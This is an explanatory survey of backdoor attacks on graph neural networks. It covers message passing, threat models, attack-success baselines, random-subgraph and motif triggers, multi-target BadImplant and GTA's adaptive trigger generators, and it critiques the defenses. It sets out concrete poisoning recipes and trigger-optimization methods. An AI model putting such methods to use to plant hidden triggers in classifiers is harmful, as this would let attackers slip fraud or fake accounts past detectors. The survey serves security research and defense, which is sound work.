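# Backdoor attacks on graph neural networks

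## Graph neural networks, backdoors and how attacks are measured

A graph neural network is a machine learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of objects (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). Researchers have built such networks to flag toxic molecules, fraudulent payments and fake accounts. A backdoor attack tampers with the model's training so that it gives an answer chosen by the attacker whenever a small pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. The first backdoor attacks on graph neural networks date from 2020, a few years after the first on image classifiers.

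### Graphs and what models predict from them

An n-by-n adjacency matrix A records the edges of a graph with n nodes, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Most graphs in this field also have node features, a list of d numbers describing each node. Stacking these lists gives an n-by-d matrix X. In Cora, a small citation network that attack papers often use, each node is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation, and the features record which of 1,433 words the paper contains.

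Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph. The usual example is a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, which a model labels "toxic" or "harmless". In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) also treated detecting fake Twitter accounts as graph classification. They built a graph for each account, containing the account, its followers and the users it follows, and had the model label that graph.

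Node classification assigns a label to each node in a single graph, such as a research topic to each paper in a citation network. Link prediction estimates whether an edge belongs between two nodes, as when a social network suggests a friend. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, say the usual method is a classifier that takes the representations of both endpoints and any edge features as input. According to *BadImplant* (2026), most backdoor research so far concerns node classification.

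### Message passing and pooling

A graph neural network computes a list of numbers for each node, called its representation, and updates it layer by layer. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes each layer as first aggregating the representations of a node's neighbors into one vector, then combining that vector with the node's own representation. This is called message passing. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) points out that neighbors have no natural order, so the aggregation should give the same result however they are listed, as a sum, mean or maximum does.

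Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, folded both operations into one formula, which defines the graph convolutional network (GCN):

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the representations that enter layer l, one row per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is simply X. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ is A with 1s added down the diagonal, so that every node counts among its own neighbors. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix that lists how many neighbors each node has on that count. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that the model learns, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node v, the same formula reads

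$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u} \frac{h_u^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u\,\tilde{d}_v}}\right)$$

where u runs over v and its neighbors, and $\tilde{d}$ is a node's entry in $\tilde{D}$.

For a user with four friends, $\tilde{d}_v = 5$, so the division gives the user's own features a weight of 1/5, or 0.2, in the sum. A friend with no other connections has $\tilde{d}_u = 2$, so that friend's features get a weight of 1/√10, about 0.32. A new account with a single link can therefore affect the user's next representation more than the user's own features do, which helps explain why small triggers can work.

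After one layer, a node's representation depends on its direct neighbors, and after two layers, it also depends on their neighbors. A K-layer network classifies a node using only the nodes within K edges of it, called its K-hop neighborhood. Kipf and Welling used two layers and converted the output of the second into class probabilities. They trained on 20 labeled papers per class, or 140 of Cora's 2,708 papers, but the network also used the features and citations of the unlabeled papers.

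Averaging over neighbors helps most when connected nodes tend to have similar features or the same label, a property called homophily. For example, papers tend to cite papers on the same topic, and friends tend to share interests. Homophily matters for security because a trigger that connects very dissimilar nodes stands out in a homophilous graph, and several defenses look for such edges.

Graph classification also needs a pooling function, or readout, which combines the final node representations into a single representation of the graph, for example by adding them up: $h_G = \sum_v h_v^{(K)}$. Xu and colleagues show that a sum can preserve the number of nodes of each kind, a mean only their proportions, and a maximum only which kinds are present. Researchers have proposed more elaborate pooling schemes, but the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) concludes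 that a plain sum or mean remains hard to beat on many benchmarks.

### What makes an attack a backdoor

Write f for the model, x for an input whose correct label is y, g for the trigger, and a(x, g) for the input with the trigger added. The attacker wants two things at once:

$$f(a(x, g)) = y_t \quad\text{and}\quad f(x) = y$$

where $y_t$ is the target class, the label that the attacker has chosen. The common recipe is short. The attacker picks some training examples, adds the trigger to each and changes their labels to the target class. The owner then trains the model in the ordinary way. Since the trigger is what the altered examples have in common, the model learns to associate it with the target class. In a fraud detector, a criminal could later attach the trigger to an illegal transaction and have the model pass it as legitimate.

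An evasion attack does not interfere with training. The attacker takes a model trained on clean data and searches for a change to one test input that makes the model err. This search must be repeated for each input. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, note that for attacks that add or delete edges, the computation can grow with the square of the number of nodes, which makes them infeasible on very large graphs. A backdoor attacker does most of the computation before training and afterwards only has to attach a trigger to each input.

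An older kind of poisoning alters training data to make the model inaccurate on ordinary test inputs. An owner who has kept clean validation data can detect this loss of accuracy. A backdoor attacker needs to preserve accuracy on these inputs because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, an owner who notices a substantial drop may never deploy the model.

Much of this carries over from research on images, but graphs complicate it. An image attacker can put the same few pixels in the same corner of every picture. Nodes have no fixed positions, and graphs in the same dataset vary in size, so a graph attacker must also decide which nodes the trigger will replace or attach to. Pixel values can shift by amounts too small to see, but an edge either exists or does not, which makes changes harder to hide and triggers harder to improve by small numerical steps. Unlike photographs in a training set, neighboring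 nodes can affect each other, so a trigger attached to one node can change the model's answer for others up to K edges away.

### What the attacker controls

In the more common threat model, the attacker alters training data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that collects training graphs from its users, some of whom are malicious. Dai and colleagues describe a social network that relies on user reports to label bad accounts. An attacker can plant labels by filing false reports, and plant triggers by linking fake accounts to existing users. The attacker in these papers usually sees the training graph but does not know the architecture or weights of the model that the owner will train. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model and optimizes the trigger against it. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) still treats this as the common setting. The assumption that the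 attacker can see the training graph is reasonable for a public citation network, but much less so for a bank's private graph.

In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) studied the other route, a tampered model. The attacker takes a network already trained on a general collection of graphs, changes its weights but not its architecture, and releases it. A user downloads this pretrained network, adds a small classifier on top and trains the result further on their own task (fine-tuning). The attacker does not know the classifier or the fine-tuning procedure but has a sample of the data from the user's task. In the experiments, 1 percent of that data was often enough.

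Authors often classify attackers as white-box, gray-box or black-box by how much they know, but they do not use the labels consistently. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* uses "gray-box" for an attacker who sees the training graph but not the model, while Yang and colleagues list tampering with a training set under "black-box". It is safer to check what a given attacker can read and change.

In the data-poisoning case, the defender usually knows very little about the attack. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), for example, the defender has the poisoned training graph but does not know which nodes the attacker altered, which nodes belong to triggers, or what the target class is.

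Node-level experiments also differ in whether the test nodes are present during training. In the transductive setting, the model is trained with the test nodes' features and edges but not their labels, as in Kipf and Welling's work on citation networks. In the inductive setting, the model must classify nodes that arrive later. Hamilton and colleagues had in mind services like Reddit and YouTube, where new posts, users and videos appear constantly. The inductive setting is harder for an attacker because the trigger has to work on nodes that were unavailable when it was designed. Dai and colleagues test the inductive setting by removing 20 percent of the nodes before the attack begins. They later attach triggers to half of the removed nodes and use the other half to measure accuracy on normal inputs. Xi and colleagues use the terms differently, calling graph classification "inductive" and node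 classification "transductive", so readers cannot compare settings across papers by name alone.

### Success rates and their baselines

The main measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model labels correctly. A successful attack has a high attack success rate (ASR) and a clean accuracy close to that of a model trained on unaltered data. A good defense lowers the ASR without changing clean accuracy.

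Both numbers depend on details of the test. Zhang and colleagues add triggers only to graphs whose true label differs from the target class. Dai and colleagues describe no such filter, so their protocol could count a node that already belongs to the target class as a success.

The larger problem is that ASR is above zero even without a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues measured ASR with the trigger absent from the training graphs, from the test graphs, or from both. Their Bitcoin and Twitter datasets have two classes, and COLLAB, a set of researchers' collaboration networks, has three.

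| Where the trigger appears | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Training graphs only | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Test graphs only | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Both (the full attack) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Without any attack, the Bitcoin model already labeled 40 percent of the illicit transactions as licit, which was the target class. With only two classes, every mistake on these inputs counts as a success for the attacker. The full attack had similar success rates on Bitcoin and Twitter, 78 and 82 percent, but this was an increase over the baseline of 38 percentage points on Bitcoin and 63 on Twitter. Adding the trigger to test graphs raised the Bitcoin rate to 51 percent even when the model had never seen the trigger in training, so the planted association accounts for only 27 of the 38 points.

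Having more classes does not remove the effect. When the model misclassified a graph on COLLAB, it tended to predict the target class because that class had the most training graphs. Xi and colleagues guard against this by choosing the smallest class as the target.

A clean model can also respond to the trigger itself. In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) removed every trigger from a poisoned training set, trained a GCN on what remained, and then attached triggers to test nodes. The triggers came from DPGBA, an attack designed to make trigger nodes look like ordinary ones (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*). The clean model still put 34.72 percent of the triggered Cora nodes in the target class, compared with 14.29 percent for random guessing among seven classes. On OGB-arxiv, a citation network with 40 classes,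 it put 5.4 percent there, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing. The clean model's error rate without any trigger would be a better baseline than random guessing. A plausible explanation for the clean model's response is that a trigger resembling the usual neighbors of target-class nodes pulls a node toward that class through ordinary message passing. A defender who deletes every poisoned example may therefore still face a nonzero ASR.

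The remaining quantity is the poisoning budget, the number or share of training examples that the attacker may alter. Dai and colleagues allowed 10 poisoned nodes on Cora and 160 on OGB-arxiv, which has 169,343 nodes. Only about a tenth of the nodes had labels for training, so these budgets were roughly 4 percent and 1 percent of the labeled nodes, though a tiny share of each whole graph. Budgets also vary between papers. The experiments in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* used 40 poisoned nodes on Cora and 565 on OGB-arxiv, so their ASRs are for an attacker who can poison more nodes.

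### The recurring datasets

Four node-level datasets and two molecule datasets come up repeatedly. Cora is the smallest of the four, and *A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) compares its role to that of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that students have long used to try out image classifiers. The accuracies below are for models without a backdoor. The first four rows come from Dai and colleagues, and the molecule rows come from Xi and colleagues.

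| Dataset | What it contains | Size | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Papers in AI, linked by citations | 2,708 nodes, 5,429 edges | 7 | 83.1% |
| Pubmed | Papers, linked by citations | 19,717 nodes, 44,338 edges | 3 | 84.9% |
| Flickr | Image captions, linked by shared properties | 89,250 nodes, 899,756 edges | 7 | 46.4% |
| OGB-arxiv | Papers, linked by citations | 169,343 nodes, 1,166,243 edges | 40 | 65.5% |
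| AIDS | Molecules, active or inactive | 2,000 graphs, about 16 atoms each | 2 | 93.9% |
| Toxicant | Molecules, active or inactive | 10,315 graphs, about 19 atoms each | 2 | 95.4% |

The last column helps in judging claims that an attack or a defense "preserves accuracy". In Toxicant, 87 percent of the molecules belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would score 87 percent. On Flickr, a model can keep its full clean accuracy and still mislabel more than half of the ordinary nodes.

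## Fixed subgraph triggers in graph classification

The simplest trigger for a graph classifier is a small random graph that the attacker reuses for every input. Zhang and colleagues introduced this subgraph-based backdoor attack in 2020, and later papers call it SBA. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or optimize the trigger, so SBA is a natural baseline for more elaborate attacks.

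### Building and planting the trigger

The attacker first chooses a trigger size t, the number of nodes in the trigger, and a trigger density ρ, the share of its node pairs that have an edge:

$$\rho = \frac{2e}{t(t-1)}$$

where e is the number of edges. The attacker also picks a random-graph model, which draws a trigger of roughly this size and density, and a poisoning rate, the share of training graphs to alter. By default, Zhang and colleagues used a trigger with 20 percent as many nodes as the average graph, a density of 0.8 and a poisoning rate of 5 percent. They rejected a complete subgraph (density 1) because a defender could simply search for complete subgraphs.

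Their default random-graph model, Erdős–Rényi, connects each pair of nodes independently with probability ρ. They also tried two models that imitate real networks. The small-world model arranges the nodes in a ring, links each to its nearest neighbors and then moves one end of many edges to random nodes. Preferential attachment adds nodes one at a time and is more likely to link them to nodes that already have many edges. At a density of 0.4, Erdős–Rényi triggers had higher success rates than either alternative. They suspect that the more natural-looking triggers resemble parts of clean graphs, which makes it harder for the model to learn to associate them with the target class.

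To insert the trigger, the attacker picks t nodes at random in a training graph, matches them at random to the trigger's nodes, and replaces the edges among them with the trigger's edges. This adds no nodes and leaves the edges between the chosen nodes and the rest of the graph unchanged. The attacker then changes the graph's label to the target class, and the owner trains the model as usual. At test time, the attacker rewires a new graph in the same way.

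Twitter graphs average 63 nodes, so the trigger has 13. At a density of 0.8, about 62 of the 78 pairs of trigger nodes have an edge. About half the pairs in a typical Twitter graph already have an edge, so 13 random nodes start with about 41 edges among them. By this estimate, the rewiring changes about 38 of the graph's 1,953 pairs, or 2 percent. The attacker rewires about 49 of the 987 training graphs, chosen at random, so roughly half of them already have the target label, "genuine".

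| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the trigger | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Expected edges in the trigger | 2.4 | 62 | 84 |
| Poisoned training graphs | 22 | 49 | 166 |
| ASR | 78% | 82% | 75% |
| Same graphs, no trigger, clean model | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Accuracy on clean graphs, before and after the attack | 73%, 70% | 71%, 69% | 78%, 75% |

These results are for GIN, an architecture that sums over neighbors. Two other architectures gave similar success rates on Twitter, 81 and 84 percent. The attack would be harder on the real Twitter than in these experiments, because the attacker would have to add and delete links among 13 randomly chosen accounts.

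### What the model has learned

The triggers also influence a clean model's predictions, so the backdoor accounts for only part of each attack success rate. That part is 27 percentage points on Bitcoin, 58 on Twitter and 23 on COLLAB. On Bitcoin, a three-node trigger can only be a triangle, a two-edge path or a single edge, all of which are common in ordinary transaction graphs.

Zhang and colleagues then drew a new random trigger for every poisoned Twitter graph and every test graph, keeping only the size and density fixed. The ASR was 81 percent, against 82 percent with a single fixed trigger. They suspect that the random triggers are structurally similar and may even be isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the order of their nodes. Isomorphic triggers must be rare at this size, since there are more than two million non-isomorphic graphs with 13 nodes and 62 edges. A more likely explanation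 is that the model learned to recognize a general property, such as an unusually dense group of nodes, rather than an exact pattern.

Another experiment fits this explanation. It varied the average density of the Twitter graphs between 0.1 and 0.5 by deleting random edges, and kept the trigger's density at 0.3. The ASR tended to fall as the graphs became denser, but it also dipped where their density matched the trigger's. A trigger therefore seems to work by contrast with its surroundings. The only node feature in these datasets is the node's degree (its number of edges), so rewiring changes the features too. On average, each node in the Twitter trigger gains about three edges.

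This makes the backdoor harder to remove, because a defender who recovers the exact trigger from one poisoned graph and deletes every copy of it would still leave the model responsive to millions of other triggers.

### Where to put the trigger

Besides random nodes, Zhang and colleagues tried placing the trigger on the nodes with the most edges, the nodes with the fewest, and a densely connected group. On Twitter, the attack success rate was 82 percent with random placement, 68 with the highest-degree nodes, 55 with the lowest-degree nodes and 28 with the dense group. The backdoored model already put 28 percent of untriggered Twitter graphs in the target class, so a trigger in a dense group had no effect. This may also be because a dense trigger hardly stands out among nodes that were already densely linked, although on COLLAB, whose graphs are about as dense as Twitter's, all four placements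 scored between 74 and 76 percent.

An attacker can also choose where to put the trigger by using an explainer, a method that scores how much a prediction depended on each node, edge or feature. Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, ran GNNExplainer on a clean model and put the trigger on the most or the least important nodes of each graph. They used the datasets Mutagenicity (molecules) and facebook_ct1 (Facebook activity graphs).

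| Dataset and model | Random nodes | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GIN | 98.2% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| facebook_ct1, GIN | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Mutagenicity, GraphSAGE | 79.7% | 73.6% | 82.2% |
| facebook_ct1, GraphSAGE | 64.2% | 67.2% | 69.6% |

Triggers placed on the least important nodes did about as well as those placed on random nodes on GIN, and a few points better on GraphSAGE. The paper suggests that overwriting the most important part of a graph makes the classes harder to tell apart, which leaves the model less capacity for learning the trigger. *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (Xu, Abad and Picek, 2023) also found that the least important positions were generally better for triggers made of node features.

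The 2021 paper's main argument for using unimportant nodes was stealth, but its experiments measured only attack success and accuracy. *Stealthy Yet Effective* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later tested detection by running SIGNET, a learned anomaly detector, on clean and triggered molecules from the AIDS dataset. It reported the detector's AUC, the chance that SIGNET rates a random triggered graph as more anomalous than a random clean one, where 50 percent is guessing. The AUC was 98.1 percent for random placement and 97.2 percent for placement on the least important nodes, so careful placement barely helped hide the trigger in these small molecules.

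### Motifs as triggers

If contrast matters, an attacker can look for a pattern that the data lacks. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (*Motif-Backdoor*, 2022) did this with motifs, small subgraphs that recur in a type of network. They counted each of the eight connected patterns of three or four nodes in the dataset and tried each as a trigger. Absent or rare motifs usually worked best. In NCI1, a dataset of molecules, the five motifs that never occur all had higher success rates than the three that do. An attacker does not need much data to find rare motifs, since counts from 5 percent of a dataset resembled those from all of it.

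On DBLP_v1, a dataset of publication records, the best trigger was instead a common motif, which appeared about 33 times per graph in the target class and 9 times in the other class. Its ASR was 67 percent. Such a motif is evidence for the target class, so adding it might push a clean model toward that class too. Zheng and colleagues do not report how their triggers affect a clean model.

The full attack selects a motif and then places it on influential nodes. To find these nodes, the attacker shortlists those with many edges and removes each in turn to measure how much a surrogate model's output changes. Training the surrogate requires extensive queries to the target model for its confidence scores, and the paper acknowledges that these queries could expose the attack. With 10 percent of training graphs poisoned, the ASR averaged 84 percent over four datasets and three architectures.

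Random triggers of up to four nodes did much worse, reaching an attack success rate of 14 percent against a GCN on DBLP_v1. A clean GCN misclassified about 20 percent of ordinary graphs in this two-class dataset, so the random triggers probably had no useful effect. SBA's results on Twitter depended on a much larger trigger.

These experiments also conflict with the explainer results on placement. Moving the same motif from random to influential nodes raised the ASR on a GCN from 72 to 89 percent on PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, and from 32 to 65 percent on DBLP_v1. Trigger size may explain the conflict, since a trigger of at most four nodes may need an influential position, while one that covers a fifth of the graph has an effect almost anywhere.

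Zheng and colleagues also trained models on one motif and tested them with another. As with SBA's random triggers, the models had learned a family of patterns. On AIDS, a backdoor planted with a triangle was activated by triangles 84.1 percent of the time and by a four-node loop 84.6 percent. In one PROTEINS test, the training motif activated the backdoor 63 percent of the time, while the complete four-node graph, which contains all the other motifs, activated it 72 percent.

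This helps explain why a simple defense had little effect. Deleting the 10 percent of edges that joined the least similar nodes at test time lowered the ASR by only about 4 percent on average. Deleting an edge or two often turns one motif into a related one that still activates the backdoor.

### Searching for the trigger

SBA's trigger is denser than a typical part of the graph, so a defender might look for dense subgraphs. Zhang and colleagues tested this defense with an existing search method, which they gave the trigger's size. The method found the trigger in 13 percent of the triggered Bitcoin graphs, 5 percent on Twitter and 2 percent on COLLAB. The researchers then removed the edges of the detected subgraph from every graph. The ASR barely changed, ending at 71, 77 and 74 percent, while accuracy on clean graphs dropped to 53, 58 and 59 percent.

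Searching for the densest group often misses the trigger because real graphs also contain dense groups. Friends follow one another, and all the coauthors of a paper are linked. A trigger with a density of 0.8 on random nodes need not be the densest group in its graph, and in the Bitcoin dataset any natural triangle is at least as dense as the trigger. Deleting the densest group therefore tends to destroy information that the classifier needs and leave the trigger in place. An attacker can also choose a trigger sparser than the clean graphs, and such triggers still worked in the paper's tests. A randomized voting defense in the same paper did better against small triggers.

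Learned anomaly detectors are more promising because they can respond to any departure from normal structure. On AIDS, Wang and colleagues measured a detection AUC of 99.7 percent for the rarest motif and 89.4 percent for the most common one. The common motif was also a much weaker trigger, with an ASR of 56 percent, compared with 93 percent for the rarest. Removing the most anomalous 5 percent of AIDS training graphs significantly weakened the older attacks.

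Detection was harder on larger graphs. On protein graphs of about 39 nodes, the AUC for detecting four-node triggers was 70 percent for random triggers and 79 percent for the rarest motif. At that level, a defender would have to discard many clean graphs to catch most of the poisoned ones. Even so, concern about detection has led some attackers to abandon subgraphs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead remove or modify selected edges, or mask features, in *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning*.

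### Several triggers in one model

*BadImplant*, from January 2026, extends the random-subgraph attack to several target classes. The attacker draws one Erdős–Rényi trigger per target class and later picks the predicted class by choosing which trigger to insert. Yang and colleagues described multi-target graph backdoors in their 2024 survey, but *BadImplant* appears to be the first such attack on graph classification.

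The attack keeps all the original nodes and edges, adds the trigger as new nodes, and connects it to a random node in the graph with a single edge. If the dataset has node features, each trigger gets random feature values. Otherwise, each node's degree serves as its feature. For each trigger, the attacker poisons 5 percent of the training graphs in every class except the target class. With the default three triggers, the attacker poisons about 13.5 percent of a balanced ten-class dataset, compared with 5 percent for SBA.

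Experiments compared this with SBA-style rewiring, using three triggers and a GCN. Among the datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain images converted to graphs, ENZYMES contains proteins, and the Reddit graphs have no node features.

| Dataset | Clean model's accuracy | Rewiring: three ASRs | Rewiring: accuracy | *BadImplant*: three ASRs | *BadImplant*: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.6% | 3, 22, 78% | 18.1% | 100, 100, 100% | 90.5% |
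| CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 99, 99, 100% | 51.7% | 100, 100, 100% | 51.8% |
| ENZYMES | 59.2% | 20, 14, 75% | 25.0% | 93, 89, 94% | 55.8% |
| Reddit-Multi-12k | 49.6% | 58, 87, 57% | 48.7% | 100, 99, 99% | 49.1% |
| Reddit-Multi-5k | 56.6% | 64, 82, 37% | 56.5% | 99, 99, 96% | 56.3% |

The paper attributes the failures of rewiring to interference between triggers and damage to the original graphs. On MNIST and ENZYMES, a simpler explanation may be that training itself went wrong. Accuracy collapsed, and the three success rates add up to roughly 100 percent, as they would if the model ignored the trigger and put most graphs in one class. The Reddit results are better evidence for interference, because accuracy held up while the triggers worked unevenly.

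On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded at least 99 percent of the time when the trigger shrank to 2 percent of the average graph, or two to three nodes. With so few nodes, there is little room for three distinct structures, and the model probably distinguished the triggers by their feature values. On Reddit it could use only structure, and trigger size and density mattered much more. It had to distinguish random graphs drawn with the same size and density, which SBA's model treated as interchangeable. The training labels plausibly explain the difference, since SBA gave every trigger the same target class and so didn't train its model to separate them.

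With ten triggers, one for each CIFAR-10 class, the average ASR was 99.9 percent and accuracy fell from 52.6 to 49.4 percent. At the default rate, this attack poisons about 45 percent of the training set, which few attackers could do. But with three triggers, a poisoning rate of 1 percent per trigger was enough for each to succeed more than 99.7 percent of the time.

The paper tests two defenses, randomized smoothing and fine-pruning. In its version of randomized smoothing, the defender adds random noise to the node features, classifies 100 noisy copies of each graph and takes a majority vote. On MNIST, the ASR stayed above 90 percent even when the noise had cut accuracy from 90 to 60 percent. On the Reddit datasets it stayed around 99 percent, perhaps because noise on the features leaves the trigger's edges in place. In fine-pruning, the defender retrains the model briefly on clean graphs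 and removes neurons that are rarely active on them. The ASR on MNIST stayed above 90 percent while accuracy fell below 40 percent, and on the other datasets the ASR stayed above 80 percent while accuracy dropped sharply. Fine-pruning provides no certificate, although the paper describes both methods as certified defenses.

Neither test involves looking for the trigger, which may be the attack's weak point. With the default settings, a Reddit-Multi-12k trigger adds about 39 nodes and 148 edges to a graph that averages 391 nodes and 457 edges. The trigger is roughly 30 times as dense as its host and is connected to it by one edge. Using several target classes does not necessarily protect the attack. For node classification, the defense in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* groups suspicious nodes by label and can handle several target classes at once.

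## Triggers generated for each input

An attacker can also compute a new trigger for each input, usually with a small neural network called a trigger generator. Such a trigger is called adaptive. The model receives a(x, φ(x)), where φ is the generator, instead of a(x, g).

Xi and colleagues adapt the trigger to each input because a fixed trigger ignores the differences between graphs, which weakens the attack, and leaves a shared pattern that a defender can look for. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) adds that the features of a fixed trigger may clash with those of the nodes around it.

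An evasion attacker also computes a change for each input but does not alter the model, whereas a backdoor attacker has prepared the model to respond to the generator's triggers. The two attacks can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a change optimized for one input may also fool a clean model. The main comparisons below do not test for this.

### Training the generator and the network together

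Xi and colleagues introduced adaptive triggers for graphs with their Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA). Unlike in SBA, the attacker releases a tampered pretrained network. The victim then adds a classifier that the attacker doesn't know in advance, so GTA targets the graph's embedding, the representation that the network passes to that classifier.

Write $f_\theta$ for the tampered network, $f_{\theta_0}$ for the original, and $m(G; g_t)$ for a graph G with trigger $g_t$ inserted. The attacker uses two losses, each an average over a small sample of graphs from the victim's task:

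$$\ell_{\text{atk}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(m(G; g_t)) - f_\theta(G')\rVert_2, \qquad \ell_{\text{ret}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(G) - f_{\theta_0}(G)\rVert_2$$

In the attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$, G comes from outside the target class and G′ from inside it, so the loss is small when triggered graphs have embeddings similar to those of target-class graphs. The retention loss $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ is small when clean graphs keep the embeddings they had before the tampering.

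The best trigger depends on the network's weights, which in turn depend on the trigger. Xi and colleagues therefore nest one optimization inside the other, an approach known as bi-level optimization:

$$g_t^* = \arg\min_{g_t}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*(g_t), g_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(g_t) = \arg\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, g_t)$$

An exact solution would require retraining the network after every change to the trigger. GTA approximates it by repeating three steps:

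1. Hold the generator fixed and adjust the weights θ to reduce the retention loss.
2. Compute where one more such step would take the weights, θ′ = θ − ξ∇ℓ_ret, where ξ is the step size. This is the look-ahead step.
3. Adjust the generator to reduce the attack loss at θ′.

The approximation drifts, so every 20 rounds or so the attacker replaces the estimated weights with those of a fully trained network.

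The published formulas seem incomplete, because the retention loss does not contain the trigger and the original weights already make it zero. Anyone who started from those weights and followed the steps literally would never change the network, and would end up with a generator for evasion attacks. The real procedure presumably also trains the network on triggered graphs. *HeteroHBA* (2025), a later attack on graphs with several types of nodes, makes this training explicit. Its inner optimization trains a surrogate model to classify clean nodes correctly and to put poisoned nodes in the target class.

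### Building and inserting the trigger

GTA's generator takes a small subgraph of the input, three nodes by default, and computes new edges and features for it. An attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbor, first encodes every node i as a vector $z_i$. Xi and colleagues then compute

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(W_c z_i,\, W_c z_j) \ge 1/2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \tilde{X}_i = \sigma(W_f z_i + b_f)$$

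where $W_c$, $W_f$ and $b_f$ are the generator's learned parameters. Two trigger nodes share an edge if their transformed encodings point within 60 degrees of each other.

The cutoff makes training difficult because a tiny change to $W_c$ usually leaves every edge unchanged and so gives no gradient. In *No Matter What You Do*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use a similar generator in a defense. They apply the cutoff to compute the trigger but use the underlying continuous values to compute gradients.

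To insert the trigger, the attacker looks for the subgraph with the same number of nodes that can be turned into the trigger with the fewest edge additions and deletions. Finding an exact copy of a subgraph is NP-hard in general. GTA's search matches one node at a time and abandons a partial match once it is worse than the best found so far. Because the trigger and the choice of subgraph depend on each other, GTA starts from a random subgraph and alternates between updating the trigger and choosing the subgraph, three times by default.

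In an average molecule from the AIDS dataset, which has about 16 atoms, a three-node trigger can change at most three connections within the chosen subgraph, but it rewrites the features of almost a fifth of the atoms.

### What adaptation adds

Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two versions that use one trigger for every graph. In the simpler version, the trigger is a complete subgraph whose nodes share one optimized feature vector. The other version optimizes the trigger's edges and each node's features separately. In the table, "Toxicant to AIDS" means that the network was pretrained on Toxicant, then fine-tuned on AIDS. The second column gives the attacker's share of the data from the new task.

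| Task | Attacker's data | Complete subgraph | Optimized universal trigger | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicant to AIDS | 0.2% | 64.1% | 70.2% | 91.4% |
| Toxicant to AIDS | 1% | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| Toxicant to AIDS | 5% | 91.3% | 97.2% | 100% |
| AIDS to Toxicant | 0.2% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 94.3% |
| AIDS to Toxicant | 1% | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% |
| AIDS to Toxicant | 5% | 84.6% | 86.1% | 100% |

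When the attacker had only four of the 2,000 molecules in AIDS, the smallest amount tested, a better universal trigger raised the ASR by 6 percentage points, and adapting the trigger to each graph added another 21. With 20 molecules, adaptation added 2.5 points, which suggests that on AIDS it mainly reduced the amount of data an attacker needs. On Toxicant, adaptation still added 14 points when the attacker had about 500 molecules, or 5 percent of the data.

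The differences between columns are more reliable than the absolute values, because Xi and colleagues chose the triggered test graphs at random and do not describe excluding those already in the target class. That class makes up 20 percent of AIDS and 13 percent of Toxicant. GTA reduced clean accuracy by 2.1 points with four AIDS molecules and by 0.2 points with 100.

GTA also worked on a public network that other researchers had pretrained on 456,000 molecules. With 1 percent of the Toxicant data, its ASR was 96.4 percent when the victim added a simple neural classifier. It was 99.5 percent with naive Bayes, 94.0 percent with gradient boosting and 90.1 percent with a random forest, although the attacker had not prepared for any of them. With the random forest, the universal trigger did nearly as well, at 88.0 percent.

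Xi and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers because simple classifiers respond roughly in proportion to changes in the embedding. It may be enough for the classifier to meet a weaker condition, which is to give similar embeddings the same label. Such a classifier will assign the target label to a triggered graph whose embedding lies among those of target-class graphs.

### Why Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor

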